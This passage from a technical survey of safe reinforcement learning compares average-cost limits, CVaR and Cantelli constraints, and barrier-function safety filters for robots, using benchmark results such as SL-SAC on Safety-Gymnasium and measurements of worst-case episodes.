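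The method needs no model of the robot, and the budget can change after training. On the double pendulum, policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets. But each additional cost limit would add another variable to the state, which may slow learning.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. If C is the total cost of an episode,

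CVaR_ε = min over k of ( k + E[ max(0, C − k) ]/ε ).

The minimum lies at the cost k that separates the worst share ε of episodes from the rest. In the example with ten bad episodes, CVaR_0.1 is 250. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) instead labels CVaR by the share of episodes left out, so the level for the worst tenth is 0.9.

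A policy with CVaR_ε ≤ b also has an average cost of at most b, and at most a fraction ε of its episodes cost more than b. Limiting only the probability of exceeding b is a weaker constraint. The policy in the example satisfies P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1, and still would if the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each.

A Lagrangian method can enforce the stricter limit by using CVaR in place of the average:

ν ← max(0, ν + η(CVaR_ε − b)).

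In the example, the excess is now 225 instead of 0, so the penalty rises. Keswani and colleagues use this rule in their algorithm SL-SAC, which also trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future costs for each state and action.

The drawback is that rare episodes provide little data. In a batch of 20 episodes, only two determine CVaR_0.1. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε, which is about 3δ for the worst tenth of episodes and 10δ for the worst hundredth.

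*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses all the episodes in a batch by limiting the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost together:

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ b.

For ε = 0.1, the average cost must be at least three standard deviations below the limit. This condition guarantees P(C > b) ≤ ε for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so it is stricter than necessary for most of them. It is also stricter than a limit on CVaR. In the example, σ is 75, so the policy fails the condition by a wide margin.

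Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC against five other off-policy algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was within the limit on every task, and was the lowest or joint lowest on seven. Among the methods that met the limit, it had the highest return on four tasks, all of them velocity tasks. It did worse on the navigation tasks. When the point robot had to circle an area, SL-SAC had a return of 46.7, while TD3 with an ordinary adaptive multiplier had a return of 69.6 and a lower cost.

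These results provide little evidence about rare disasters, because SL-SAC limited cost over the worst *half* of episodes (ε = 0.5) and the published table contains only average costs.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst episodes. They ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes, using three or four training runs per algorithm. The table shows results for the point robot's goal task with a cost limit of 25.

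| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| TRPO-L | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-L | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO was safe on average but unsafe in its worst episodes, and it hardly performed the task. The other three algorithms were unsafe in their worst episodes and also exceeded the limit on average. FOCOPS's average cost was well above the 30.8 it had on the point robot's goal task in the CSPO comparison. Part of its problem here is therefore that it failed to meet the average limit, which may reflect the settings of these runs.

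Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on this task, including a remaining-budget variable and a limit on CVaR. As they tightened the constraints, return fell towards zero, yet the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, however, several methods brought that average under 25 without a collapse in return. One of them was a Lagrangian method with a lower limit on the average cost over all episodes.

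Their explanation is that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. This may be why Sauté TRPO succeeded on Car Goal. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position to avoid unsolvable problems, whereas the goal task in Safety-Gymnasium has a new layout in every episode.

### Keeping out of forbidden states

To prevent collisions, a designer may want every state to satisfy a condition. With a barrier function h, this condition is h(s) ≥ 0 at every step.

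A CMDP can require an agent to avoid forbidden states entirely by assigning a cost of 1 to each step in such a state and setting the limit b to 0, because an average of non-negative costs is zero only if practically every episode costs zero. But a Lagrangian method can then never lower its multiplier, because the average cost cannot fall below the limit. Narava and colleagues used a limit of zero for FOCOPS, PPO-L and TRPO-L when comparing these methods with their own safety filter, so the baselines ran in a setting poorly suited to their multiplier rule.

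One kind of safety filter uses a function h that is nonnegative exactly when a state is safe. It corrects each action so that the predicted next state s′ satisfies h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), for a constant α between 0 and 1. If there is always an action that satisfies this condition and the predictions are correct, an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe, even early in training.

Finding a suitable h is difficult. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is driving towards a wall at 15 m/s. It needs 22.5 metres to stop. If h is the distance to the wall, h is still positive at 20 metres, even though a crash is inevitable. A valid h has to subtract the stopping distance, so the designer must know how well the brakes work. The equivalent formula for a walking robot with many joints is hard to write down.

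Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn such a function from recorded data. Their starting point is the rule

h(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of h(s′) ),

where ℓ is negative in forbidden states. A state therefore counts as safe only if it is permitted and some action leads to another safe state. Since the data contain only some of the possible actions, the method has to estimate the best next state from those. Tayal and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe only for the idealised case without learning errors, and their filter still needs a model of the dynamics when it runs.

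Narava and colleagues needed a million recorded steps to train their dynamics model, the same number the agent itself then took. Their filter still did not eliminate violations.

### The case for limiting the average

Average-cost limits are practical because the expected total cost is a sum of one term per step. This makes it linear in the occupation measure, gives it value functions and advantages, and leads to strong duality and the closed-form update of FOCOPS. The variance of the total cost can't be written as such a sum using only the original state, so *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* has to add the cost so far to the state before it can use CPO's method.

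For some costs, such as energy use and wear, the average is what matters because they add up over many episodes. Suppose the costs in the example are units of energy and a robot makes 10,000 independent trips. The expected total is 250,000 units, with a standard deviation of 7,500, or 3%. Someone who pays for the total has little reason to care that a tenth of the trips used all the energy. Forcing every trip below 25 units could reduce reward without any benefit.

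Strict limits can also be impossible to meet. Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC in the driving simulator MetaDrive with a limit of 0.1 on the cost per episode. Every method ended above the limit, which they attributed to unpredictable traffic. A rule that no episode may contain a collision would be even harder to meet, and Sootla and colleagues accept that requiring safety with probability 1 is too restrictive for some applications.

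A designer who worries about bad episodes can also keep an ordinary algorithm and lower its limit. Keswani and colleagues' bound guarantees that if the average cost is at most εb, the worst fraction ε of episodes costs at most b on average. For example, to keep the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 25, the designer would set the limit at 2.5. This limit is far stricter than necessary when costs are similar in every episode, and it helps only if the algorithm meets it.
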